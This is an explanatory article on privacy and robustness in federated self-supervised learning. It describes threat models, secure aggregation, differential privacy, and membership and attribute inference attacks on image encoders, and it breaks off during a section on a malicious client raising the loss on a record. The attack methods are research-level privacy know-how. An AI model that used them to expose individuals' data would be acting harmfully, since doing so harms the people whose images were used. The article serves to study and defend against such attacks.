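# Privacy and robustness of federated self-supervised learning

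## Federated training, self-supervised learning and their attackers

Federated self-supervised learning lets many parties, such as phones, hospitals or the owners of street cameras, train one neural network on unlabelled data that never leaves them. Each party trains a copy of the network on its own records and sends the result to a server, which combines the copies and sends the combination back. The method joins two older ideas, federated learning and self-supervised learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named federated learning and tested it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), as a way to train on data that people cannot or will not hand over. Self-supervised learning removes the need for labels by taking the training target from the data itself, for instance the next word of a sentence or a second, altered copy of a photograph.

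Federated training and self-supervised learning fit together because devices with cameras produce far more pictures than anyone will ever label, and many of those pictures are private. Federated training protects this privacy only partially. The raw data stay with the participants, but they send out updates computed from the data, and every participant ends up with the trained network. McMahan and colleagues observed that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will usually contain much less. That is true, but it is a weak guarantee, because it still allows an update to contain everything in the data. Training is also open to attack, since anyone who can join can send in a harmful update.

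Researchers developed most of the known attacks by studying networks trained with labels. Self-supervised learning doesn't use labels, so attackers can't falsify them or read private information from them. Whether this helps or hurts attackers overall is not obvious, and it depends a good deal on who they are.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server holds the current global model, a long list of numbers (weights) written $w_t$. It picks a set of clients $S_t$, often at random, and broadcasts $w_t$ to them. Each chosen client *k* then trains on its own $n_k$ records in the ordinary way: it splits them into small batches, computes the gradient of the loss on each batch, takes a step downhill, and goes through the whole local dataset one or more times. It uploads the weights it ends with, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server takes an average,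 weighted by the amount of data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\; w_{t+1}^k$$

If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 images, their models get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the average. The server then broadcasts the new model and the next round begins. This procedure is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. In its plain version, the server does not verify each $n_k$, so a client can get a larger weight by overstating how much data it has.

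Clients take many steps between uploads to save communication. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues needed 197,500 batch updates to reach 86% accuracy with all the data in one place. FedAvg reached 85% in 2,000 rounds. The local steps also affect what a snooping server can learn. If a client takes a single step on all its data, the server can subtract $w_t$ from the upload and read off the exact gradient. If a client with 600 records makes five passes in batches of 10, it takes 300 steps, and the server recovers only their total, which is usually harder to trace back to individual records.

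The number of clients varies widely. In "cross-silo" training, a handful of institutions take part in every round. In "cross-device" training, the server samples perhaps ten thousand phones out of ten million each round, so a given phone may take part only rarely.

### Where the target comes from

Self-supervised objectives fall into two broad families, and for an attacker the difference between them matters more than it first appears.

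In one family of methods, the model predicts a hidden part of the data. A language model on a phone keyboard reads the words so far and predicts the next one, which is why McMahan and colleagues call typed text "self-labeled". Other text models predict words hidden in the middle of a sentence. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does the same for images with a masked autoencoder. The method cuts an image into patches, hides a large share of them at random (75%, say), and passes only the visible patches through the encoder. A small second network, the decoder, learns to fill in the missing pixels.

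In self-supervised learning, whoever supplies the data also supplies the training targets. Someone who types the same slogan fifty times creates fifty sets of training examples, targets included, that no annotator checks. Similarly, someone who supplies an image for masked training also supplies the hidden patches that the model learns to predict.

In the other family, the target is another view of the same image, meaning a randomly altered copy. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), creates views by cropping, colour distortion and blur. An encoder turns each view into a vector, its embedding, and a small extra network called the projection head maps that vector into the space where the loss applies. Training pulls the two views of one image together and pushes them away from the views of every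 other image in the batch. Those other views serve as "negatives", and SimCLR does better with many of them. A batch of 8,192 images gives each view 16,382 negatives.

Two well-known variants change what each embedding is compared with. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which keeps a queue of embeddings from recent batches as negatives, so it can use many negatives without a large batch. A second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, computes the queued embeddings. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which uses no negatives. An "online" network takes one view of an image and predicts what a slow-moving "target" network outputs for the other view. In principle, the two networks could satisfy this objective by producing the same vector for every image.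 Grill and colleagues never observed that collapse, and they credit the combination of the slow-moving target and the predictor, a small additional network on the online side.

These two-view methods train without labels, so an attacker cannot poison them by labeling an unaltered photograph of a dog as a cat, as is possible in supervised training. An attacker who controls only the data has to change the pixels so that the views made from them mislead the encoder, and the honest client's software still selects the crops. A malicious client has more options because it can also replace the augmentations or the loss.

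The families are less distinct than this account suggests. *Understanding the Robustness of Distributed Self-Supervised Learning Frameworks Against Non-IID Data* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the masked objective as one that aligns the embeddings of the hidden and visible parts of an image, which closely resembles aligning two views. Still, an attacker who supplies a masked image also supplies the training target, however the loss is written. There is also a smaller group of methods, such as Barlow Twins, that mainly decorrelate embeddings. Two-view methods predominate in federated work on images, according to the survey *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025).

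### The contrastive loss, computed once

The usual contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. Take the embedding of one view. Let $s_+$ be its similarity to the embedding of the other view of the same image (the positive), and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ its similarities to *K* negatives. The loss for that view is

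$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

Each similarity is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The formula can be read as a classifier that predicts which of the K + 1 embeddings came from the same image as the first view. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct embedding.

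If the temperature τ is 0.5, the positive has similarity 0.9 and two negatives have similarities 0.1 and 0.0, then dividing the similarities by τ gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0. Their exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00. The positive's share of the sum is 6.05 / 8.27, or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31.

If the first negative is instead a near-duplicate of the image, with similarity 0.8, the loss rises to about 0.69, even though the image and its two views are unchanged. This dependence on the other images in the batch, which an ordinary classification loss does not have, makes it hard to bound one record's influence for a formal privacy guarantee. BYOL's loss for a pair of views does not depend on the other images. It is 2 minus twice the views' similarity, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.2.

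### What leaves the client, and what people do with the encoder

A two-view method uses several networks, and clients upload only some of them. In the general framework of *Divergence-aware Federated Self-Supervised Learning* (Zhuang, Wen and Zhang, 2022), clients upload the online encoder, plus the predictor if the method has one. BYOL's target encoder stays on the client. Systems differ on whether clients also upload the projection head. This choice affects privacy because an attacker who has both the head and the encoder can compute something close to the training loss on a record of interest, while an attacker who has only the encoder can compute only the record's embeddings.

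After training, users discard the head and keep the encoder. They then use labelled data to train a small model on top, called the downstream classifier. Linear evaluation, the standard test of an encoder's quality, freezes the encoder and trains one linear layer on its embeddings. Some users adjust the whole network with whatever labels they have. *Self-Supervised Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity for Label-Scarce Diatom Classification* (2026) describes a typical use. Institutions jointly pretrain a masked autoencoder on unlabelled microscope images of algae, averaging their models with FedAvg, and each then adapts the shared encoder with its few labelled samples.

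Zhuang and colleagues measured how much clients gain from training together. They split CIFAR-10 among five clients so that each held only two of the ten classes, and trained BYOL. Linear evaluation gave 75.0% when each client trained alone, 79.4% with plain federated averaging, and 90.5% for an encoder trained on all the data in one place. With labels for only 1% of the images, the gain from federation was larger, from 61.4% to 70.5%. Parties therefore have a reason to take part, even though much of the benefit of pooling is lost. As a result, many classifiers depend on one encoder whose training their owners never inspected. This makes the encoder an attractive place for an attacker to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input.

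A little under half of the remaining gap comes from non-IID data, meaning that clients' data follow different distributions. When every client held all ten classes, plain federated averaging reached 84.3%. To narrow the gap, Zhuang and colleagues' own FedEMA blends the global model into each client's local one according to how far the two have diverged, while *L-DAWA* (Ur Rehman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) weights each layer of a client's model by its angle to the previous global model. The choice of objective may also help. Chen and colleagues' 2026 analysis concludes that masked training withstands non-IID data better than contrastive training does. Their proof covers linear encoders and an artificial split of classes, but their experiments with full-size networks support the same conclusion.

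### Four attackers

*Simple Yet Effective* (2025), a paper on extracting private text from federated language models, classifies attackers by whether they are a client or the server and whether they follow the protocol. An attacker that follows the protocol and only studies what it receives is called "honest-but-curious", "semi-honest" or "curious", while one that departs from the protocol is called malicious.

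| Attacker | Sees | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Curious server | Each client's upload in each round, unless cryptography hides it; every global model | Nothing beyond its normal duties |
| Malicious server | The same | Which model each client receives, who takes part, how the averaging works |
| Curious client | Its own data; the global model in the rounds it joins | Nothing beyond honest training |
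| Malicious client | The same as a curious client | Its data, its loss, its training steps, the update it uploads |

A curious server can learn private information from a user's upload without an attack algorithm. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model. Such a model commonly has parameters that each belong to one vocabulary word, and the gradient for those parameters is zero unless the user typed that word. The non-zero entries therefore reveal which words the user recently typed.

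A curious client sees less detail than a curious server because it receives only averages of the clients' uploads, especially when there are many participants. If there are two clients and their dataset sizes are known, either can subtract its own contribution from the new global model and obtain the other's upload exactly. With a thousand clients, the subtraction yields only the average of the other 999 uploads.

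Some attackers take no part in federated training. One may download the finished encoder or pay to query it. Another may get a few images or sentences into an honest client's dataset by posting them where the client collects data. This is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters only training data. A malicious client can do more because it also chooses how to train and what to send, which is called model poisoning.

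Attacks also differ in timing. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (Wei and Liu, 2024) places reconstruction from gradients during training, attribute inference (deducing a sensitive property of a record) once the model is in use, and membership inference (deciding whether a record was in the training data) at either stage. A defence that covers only training therefore leaves out attribute inference and any membership inference carried out once the model is in use.

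### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

In federated averaging, the server needs only the sum of the clients' updates. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to prevent the server from reading any individual update. In the simplest version that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 2 and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first and second share the mask 40, the first and third share 25, and the second and third share 90. The first client sends 5 + 40 + 25 = 70. The second sends 7 − 40 + 90 = 57. The third sends 2 − 25 − 90, which wraps around to 87. Each number looks random to the server, but their sum, 214, wraps around to 14, which is 5 + 7 + 2.

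Most of the protocol deals with phones that drop out halfway and leave their masks uncancelled. The remaining clients hold pieces of the missing phones' secrets and can jointly reconstruct them. A second mask on every update stops a server from unmasking a client's update by falsely declaring the client missing. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that at Google the computation required grew with the square of the group size, which limited a group to hundreds of users.

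Secure aggregation leaves gaps in both privacy and robustness. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can bypass it by giving clients different models, regardless of how many take part and even if the cryptography is perfect. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) points out, in the context of medical donors, that hiding the intermediate messages does not bound what the released model reveals about a person. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that most methods for detecting poisoned updates have to examine them individually, which secure aggregation prevents by hiding every upload from the server.

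Differential privacy addresses the released result. It is a mathematical limit on how much one contribution can change the distribution of trained models. A randomised training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets *D* and *D′* and any set *S* of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A small ε means that an observer of the model can hardly tell which dataset produced it, and δ allows for a tiny chance that this guarantee fails. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting the size of each contribution and adding random noise.

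The privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as "neighbouring". Under record-level privacy, they differ in one record, such as a single photograph, while under client-level privacy they differ in all of one client's data. If a phone holds five thousand photographs of the same child, record-level privacy protects each photograph, but the child's face may still have a clear influence on the model. Client-level privacy protects all the photographs together but requires more noise. A model can tolerate that noise with a million phones, but with ten hospitals, hiding one hospital's entire contribution would leave little worth learning, so record-level privacy is usually the practical choice there.

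The privacy guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after summing the updates, the guarantee covers the published model, but a curious server has already seen the updates without noise. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for biological data, therefore treats secure aggregation and differential privacy as complements. Secure aggregation keeps individual updates from the server, and differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the sum or the finished model.

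### How to score an attack

Two metrics are enough to evaluate a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the downstream classifier labels as the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which a good backdoor leaves almost unchanged to avoid detection. Peak signal-to-noise ratio is a common measure for reconstructed images and rises as the pixel error falls.

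Accuracy can hide how much a membership inference attack reveals. Researchers long reported accuracy on a test set in which half the examples were members of the training data, so guessing scores 50%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) illustrates this with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first reliably exposes anyone.

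Real attacks have this problem too. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple method that calls a record a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low. Its overall accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where its predictions were most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. It could reliably identify only non-members, by their high loss.

They therefore recommend fixing a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true-positive rate there. At 0.1%, this is the share of members the attack catches while wrongly flagging only one non-member in a thousand. The loss attack caught no members at that rate. The area under the full curve of true against false positives (AUC), also a popular measure, has the same defect as accuracy, since more than half of it can come from false-positive rates that no attacker could use. *LeakBoost*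 (2026) calls the low-rate measure the convention in recent work and keeps AUC as a supplement. Many older results give only accuracy or AUC, and a modest value for either does not show that a model was safe.

Under record-level differential privacy, a membership attack on a record can have a true-positive rate of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives can identify at most 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the multiplier is 2,981 and the guarantee rules out almost nothing at that false-positive rate, though actual attacks may still perform poorly.

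Membership inference attacks that use a classifier's loss do not carry over directly to self-supervised encoders. Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game in which the attacker receives a record with its label, and their attacks use the classifier's loss on that pair. An encoder trained on unlabelled images has no labels and outputs no class probabilities, so the attacker must first find another quantity that differs between members and non-members.

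## What a trained encoder reveals about its training images

Two research groups tested membership inference on contrastive models in 2021 and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Liu, Qu and colleagues distinguished training images from other images with up to 96.5% accuracy (*EncoderMI*, 2021). He and Zhang concluded that contrastive models are less vulnerable to membership inference than supervised ones (*Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, 2021).

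Both results can be right, because the two groups attacked different outputs. Liu and colleagues queried the encoder itself, while He and Zhang queried a classifier built on top of it. Both groups trained their models centrally, but their attacks also apply to federated encoders, because every client receives a copy of the encoder and can query it without limit, even if the client ignores everything it saw during training.

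### Comparing views of one photograph

A good contrastive encoder gives similar embeddings to two views of any image, including images it has never seen. But over hundreds of passes it also overfits to its training images, so the embeddings of their views end up closer together than those of comparable new images. Liu and colleagues found that as training on CIFAR-10 went on, the average similarity between views rose for training images and fell for other images.

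To test whether a photograph was in the training set, the attacker makes ten random views of it, gets their embeddings from the encoder and computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives 45 numbers. High similarities suggest that the encoder was trained on the photograph. To learn how high they need to be, the attacker trains a "shadow" encoder on its own images. In the experiments, the attacker had 20,000 images, trained the shadow encoder on half of them and held back the rest. Because the attacker knows which images the shadow encoder was trained on, it can label each image's 45 similarities "member" or "non-member" and train a small classifier on them. It then applies the classifier to the similarities from the target encoder.

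The most accurate version sorts the 45 similarities and feeds them to a small neural network. The simplest version averages them and compares the average with a threshold. For example, if a threshold of 0.90 best separates the shadow encoder's members from its non-members, a photograph whose similarities average 0.93 on the target encoder counts as a member, and one with an average of 0.85 does not.

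The attacker only needs to submit images and read the embeddings, without access to the encoder's weights. Knowing more about the encoder helps only a little. Liu and colleagues varied whether the attacker knew the kind of data, the network architecture and the training algorithm, and tested all eight combinations. An attacker who knew none of them had to guess, and might train the shadow encoder with SimCLR when the target used MoCo. With the sorted version, accuracy rose from 86.2% for the least informed attacker to 91.4% for the best informed on CIFAR-10. On two other collections of small photographs, it rose from 81.9% to 90.1% (STL10) and from 88.7% to 96.5% (Tiny-ImageNet). Attacks designed for classifiers did little better than random guessing on the same encoders.

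The attack is less of a threat to privacy than these numbers suggest. The best-informed attacker on CIFAR-10 had a precision of 90.1% and identified 93.5% of members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that implies a false-positive rate of about 10%. If only one candidate image in a hundred were a member, more than nine in ten of the images the attacker labelled as members would be non-members. Liu and colleagues did not report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many people the attack could expose with confidence.

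The conditions also favoured the attacker. Each target encoder trained on 10,000 images for 1,600 epochs (full passes over the data), and the attack was less accurate when the training set was larger. Stopping training early also reduced the attack's accuracy, but it made downstream classifiers less accurate too. Small datasets can still be realistic. Liu and colleagues had in mind, for example, hospitals that pretrain an encoder together, where one hospital could look for another's patients in the training data.

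### The comparison with supervised models

He and Zhang asked whether training without labels makes a model leak more or less about its training images. They trained SimCLR and supervised models with three architectures on eight image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10, two face datasets (CelebA and UTKFace) and three scene datasets. They then turned each SimCLR encoder into a classifier, as in linear evaluation, using the labels of the same training images. For both kinds of model, the attacker saw the classifier's output.

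They then ran existing attacks on both the supervised and contrastive models. One attack trains a small network on the classifier's two highest class probabilities and on whether its prediction is correct. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, this attack was 93.1% accurate against the supervised model and 62.5% against the contrastive one. With the larger ResNet-50 on STL10, the figures were 81.0% and 62.0%.

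He and Zhang attribute the difference to overfitting, which they measured as the gap between a classifier's accuracy on its training images and its accuracy on new ones. In the CIFAR-100 case, the gap was 67.8 percentage points for the supervised model and 24.9 for the contrastive model. Across models and datasets, the attack was more successful when the gap was larger. They argue that the contrastive model overfits less because its encoder is trained only on cropped and recoloured views of each image. The unaltered images are used only to fit the last linear layer, which has little capacity to memorise them.

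This account is sound for the classifier, but we can learn little about the encoder from it. Liu and colleagues tried the same kind of attack, using the class probabilities from a CIFAR-10 classifier built on their target encoder. It was 55.1% accurate, while comparing views of each image identified the same encoder's training images with 91% accuracy. Most of the information the encoder revealed about its training images was therefore missing from the classifier's output. He and Zhang did submit several views of each image, but they combined the class probabilities rather than the similarities between embeddings, and the attack was no stronger.

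Another weakness of the comparison is that He and Zhang pretrained every contrastive encoder on STL10's 100,000 unlabelled images before training it on the images the attack would target, whereas the supervised models started from scratch. The extra data may explain part of the smaller gap. It also makes the contrastive models better classifiers in many cases. On STL10 with ResNet-18, for example, the contrastive model was 72.6% accurate and the supervised one 53.8%.

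### Attribute inference and the limits of Talos

Attribute inference threatens anyone whose image later passes through the encoder, while membership inference threatens the people whose images were used to train it. He and Zhang assume an attacker that has obtained a person's embedding but not the photograph, which can happen when a phone computes the embedding and sends it to a server for further processing. The attacker also has a set of embeddings labeled with the sensitive attribute, and it trains a small network on them to predict the attribute from an embedding.

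On UTKFace, the model's task was to classify gender, and the sensitive attribute was race, in five categories. With ResNet-18, the attacker inferred race correctly for 70.1% of faces from the contrastive embeddings and for 42.2% from the supervised ones. Always guessing the most common category would have been correct for 42.1%, so the attacker learned almost nothing about race from the supervised embeddings.

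The training objectives explain this difference. A network trained to classify gender can discard whatever doesn't help with gender. A contrastive encoder has to tell each image apart from all the others, and its developer wants it to serve tasks that nobody has specified yet. It therefore keeps a great deal of information about each face, and the attacker's task is one more downstream task that this information supports. In most cases, even an attacker with only a tenth of the labelled embeddings did better against the contrastive models than an attacker with all of them did against the supervised ones.

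He and Zhang's defence, Talos, trains the encoder against an imagined attacker. A second network, the adversarial classifier, tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the embedding. The encoder then minimises

$$L_{\text{Talos}} = L_{\text{contrastive}} - \lambda L_C$$

where $L_C$ is the adversarial classifier's loss. Because of the minus sign, the encoder gains by making the adversarial classifier fail. The factor λ sets how much this counts against learning useful embeddings, and values of 2 or 3 worked best on most datasets. Training alternates between the two sides, one epoch for the adversarial classifier and one for the encoder.

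On UTKFace with ResNet-18, Talos reduced the attack's accuracy from 70.1% to 60.2%, about a third of the way to the accuracy of guessing. Accuracy on the official task hardly changed, and membership inference did not become easier. Olympus, a rival defence, hid the attribute better, but it retrains the whole network on the original images, which made membership inference easier. On the 100-category scene dataset with ResNet-50, membership attacks were 63.1% accurate against Olympus and 51.3% against Talos.

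Talos's main drawback is that it needs a label for the sensitive attribute of every training image, whereas developers usually choose self-supervised learning because their data is unlabelled. To train an encoder to hide race in a federated system, for example, each client would have to record the race of the people in its photographs. The developer must also choose the attribute before training, and the loss does not protect any others.

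### Whether contrastive models are still the safer choice

Later work does not support the general claim that self-supervised models are less exposed than supervised ones. The most direct evidence against it comes from *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023), which compared self-supervised models with a supervised model trained on the same images with the same augmentations.

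Meehan and colleagues gave the attacker a piece of a training photograph that showed only background, such as a patch of water, and asked what object was in the foreground. The attacker computed the patch's embedding, found the closest embeddings in a public set of labelled images and took a vote among their labels. This could sometimes work without any memorisation, because water often appears with boats or ducks. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a second encoder, trained on different images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted the photograph as memorised if the attack gave the right answer only with the encoder trained on it.

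After 1,000 epochs of training with VICReg, a two-view method that needs no negatives, more than 15% of the training images met that test. The reverse result, where only the encoder that had *not* seen the image was right, can happen only by chance and stayed under 5%. Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorised at least a tenth of its training set. Of the attacker's most confident 1% of guesses, nearly 95% were correct. Every self-supervised method they compared except BYOL memorised more than the supervised model.

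Their results also undercut He and Zhang's explanation. Between 250 and 1,000 epochs, VICReg's memorisation score (the difference in accuracy between the two encoders on their most confident fifth of guesses) rose from under 10 percentage points to over 30. The gap between training and test accuracy of a linear classifier on top of the encoder, the measure He and Zhang relied on, barely moved. An encoder with a small gap may therefore still have memorised a lot. He and Zhang also trained their encoders for only 100 epochs on the images under attack, and they used SimCLR, which had one of the lowest memorisation scores in the later comparison.

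In this attack, the attacker already holds part of a training photograph and learns the rest, so it is not quite membership inference. Most of the measurements used the output of the projection head, where memorisation is strongest. An attacker who receives only the encoder can detect less memorisation, although Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from the encoder's embeddings. In a federated system, keeping the projection head on the client would prevent the easiest version of the attack.

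Newer membership attacks work on encoders that EncoderMI could not attack. *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder* (Zhu, Zha and colleagues, 2025) describes PartCrop, which works without knowing how the target encoder was trained. It cuts 128 pieces out of an image, each covering 8% to 20% of it, and uses the encoder's features to measure how strongly each piece matches different regions of the whole image. For training images, the matches tend to be concentrated in fewer regions. The attack summarises each piece's pattern of matches in two numbers and passes all 256 numbers to a small classifier. The table gives the range of attack accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

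| Target encoder | EncoderMI | PartCrop |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 50–53% | 58–66% |
| DINO (two views, no negatives) | 56–66% | 56–61% |
| MoCo (two views, with negatives) | 57–62% | 74–79% |

EncoderMI performs close to chance on the masked autoencoder, which was not trained to align cropped and recoloured views. PartCrop does better there, but EncoderMI beats it on DINO for two of the three datasets. PartCrop also makes strong assumptions about the attacker, who knew half of the target's training images in these tests and needs the encoder's output for each region of the image. EncoderMI needs only one embedding per view. Its accuracy on MoCo is far below what Liu and colleagues reported, probably because the encoders here were trained on 50,000 or 100,000 images rather than 10,000.

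In *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, which the earlier studies do not. They trained three successive versions of MoCo on 20,000 images each and ran four attacks, including EncoderMI and a new one based only on the length of the embedding. The new attack fits one bell curve to the embedding lengths of known members and another to those of non-members, then checks which curve better fits the embedding length of the image being tested. It needs one query per image.

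Every attack on MoCo v3 with ResNet-50 was 91% to 98% accurate, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the attacks identified only about 1% to 6% of members. The ranking of the attacks also changes at that rate. On CIFAR-100, the length attack had the highest accuracy, 96.8%, but identified 1.8% of members at the 0.1% rate, while an attack with 91.5% accuracy identified 2.4%. Identifying 6% of members still matters for the people concerned, because with equal numbers of members and non-members it means about sixty correct identifications for every false one.

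Sun and colleagues conclude that better encoders leak more, and their average results fit that conclusion, but the link is looser than their title suggests. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the second and third versions of MoCo produced about equally useful embeddings (52.3% and 52.1% in a nearest-neighbour test), yet EncoderMI was 59% accurate on the second and 75% on the third. Every attack on the first version performed at chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 91% that Liu and colleagues obtained on the same version. Sun and colleagues used twice as many images and a different queue size, but they also trained for longer, and it isn't clear that these differences could remove the signal completely.

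It is unclear how far these findings apply to large public encoders, because the tests on them used poor non-members. Liu and colleagues attacked CLIP, OpenAI's encoder trained on 400 million captioned images, and reported 66% to 75% accuracy. To ensure that CLIP had not been trained on their non-members, they made each one by joining two photographs side by side. One crop may show only the left photograph and another only the right, so any encoder would give the two crops dissimilar outputs. Sun and colleagues tested a published MoCo encoder with ImageNet photographs as members and the tiny images of CIFAR-100 as non-members, which a program could tell apart without querying the encoder.

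He and Zhang's result still holds for the predictions of a classifier on a frozen contrastive encoder, under attacks made for classifiers. For the encoder itself, Meehan and colleagues' evidence suggests the opposite for most training methods. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues attacked a matching supervised model, so their high attack accuracies don't show whether self-supervised or supervised training exposes more members.

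An average comparison may also miss who is at risk. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, scored individual images. Their score compares encoders *f* that trained on an image *x* with encoders *g* that trained without it:

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(g(x'), g(x''))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d(f(x'), f(x''))\big]$$

Here $x'$ and $x''$ are two random views of the image, *d* is the distance between their embeddings, and each average runs over views and training runs. If the views are 0.5 apart without the image in training and 0.2 apart with it, the score is 0.3. An easy image may have views 0.2 apart in both cases and score zero. EncoderMI would tend to classify that easy image as a member even when it isn't one, because it uses a single encoder and has no baseline distance to subtract.

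Atypical images had the highest memorisation scores. Different self-supervised methods tended to memorise the same images, but supervised training memorised a substantially different set. A photograph that is safe in a supervised model may therefore be exposed in a self-supervised one, even if the self-supervised model leaks less on average. Wang and colleagues also found that encoders which memorised more did better on downstream tasks, including tasks with other kinds of images, so a defence that suppresses memorisation is likely to make the encoder less useful.

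## Membership inference by a participant in federated contrastive learning

In *Membership Information Leakage in Federated Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked federated encoders as an ordinary client trying to find out whether a given image is in the training data. Their experiments contradict the claim in *ADCA* (2026), a paper on backdoors, that federated self-supervised learning "fundamentally avoids privacy leakage risks". However, the client sees only averages, so with more than two clients, even a successful attack reveals only that somebody trained on the image, not who did.

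The clients jointly trained MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of negatives, on three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house-number digits from Google Street View). The data were non-IID, and each client did ten rounds of local training between uploads. Chen and colleagues saved the global model every 100 rounds and attacked the saved models.

The attacks need some images that the attacker knows are members and some it knows are not. This is a strong assumption for an outsider, but a client can meet it fairly easily, because its own training images are members and it can hold back a few others as non-members. It therefore doesn't need a shadow encoder like the one in EncoderMI. With non-IID data, though, a client's images may look quite different from the ones it wants to test. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker's data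 follow the same distribution as the overall training data.

### Passive attacks on the global encoder

The simplest attack is a variant of EncoderMI in which the classifier receives only the three highest similarities between an image's views. The table shows its results on a model trained for many rounds. Chen and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall. The last column is calculated from precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members.

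| Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 89.7% | 94.3% | about 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.2% | 91.1% | 96.4% | about 9% |
| SVHN | 90.5% | 90.1% | 92.4% | about 10% |

Another attack treats the encoder as a classifier. Although the encoder never learned any classes, the attacker applies softmax to its outputs to get "probabilities" that sum to one, then trains a small model on the three highest to predict membership. On CIFAR-10, the highest probability averaged 68.1% for members and 18.1% for non-members. The attacker can also use the output of any layer inside the network. Outputs from the early layers barely distinguished members from non-members, but those from the last few layers did so very well. After 500 rounds, this was the most accurate of the passive attacks.

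Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. The length of the output vectors may be the more specific cause, since Sun and colleagues could identify the training data of centrally trained encoders by vector length alone. Lengthening a vector makes its softmax probabilities more lopsided. For instance, outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%, while outputs twice as large become 87%, 12% and 2%.

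The remaining passive attack uses a linear classifier to separate members from non-members based on each image's view similarity, contrastive loss and highest probability. This attack was most useful early in training. At round 100, it did better than most of the other methods, which were only about 60% accurate. The best of three linear classifiers scored 91.2% on CIFAR-10, 95.1% on CIFAR-100 and 86.4% on SVHN, where it was less accurate than similarity alone. Computing the loss also requires the projection head, which some federated systems keep on each client.

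None of these attacks requires taking part in training. Anyone with the same encoder and a few known members could run the first two, and the third if they also had the projection head.

### Raising the loss on a record

A client can also interfere with training. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, devised such an attack for supervised federated learning. To test a record *x*, the malicious client changes its weights *W* in the direction that makes the loss on *x* worse:

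$$W \leftarrow W + \gamma\, \frac{\partial L_x}{\partial W}$$

Here γ sets the size of the step. The attacking client uploads the result, and the server averages it with the honest updates and sends out a global model that is slightly worse on *x*. If another client has *x* in its training data, its ordinary training quickly pushes the loss on *x* back down; otherwise the loss recovers more slowly. The attacker tracks this loss over the following global models to see which happens.

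Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to MoCo by using the contrastive loss, which needs no label. They describe two versions. In the static version, the attacker waits until training is over, then raises the loss on its own copy of the model and measures how fast it rises. The loss rises faster for non-members. With the best threshold, this attack was more than 80% accurate.

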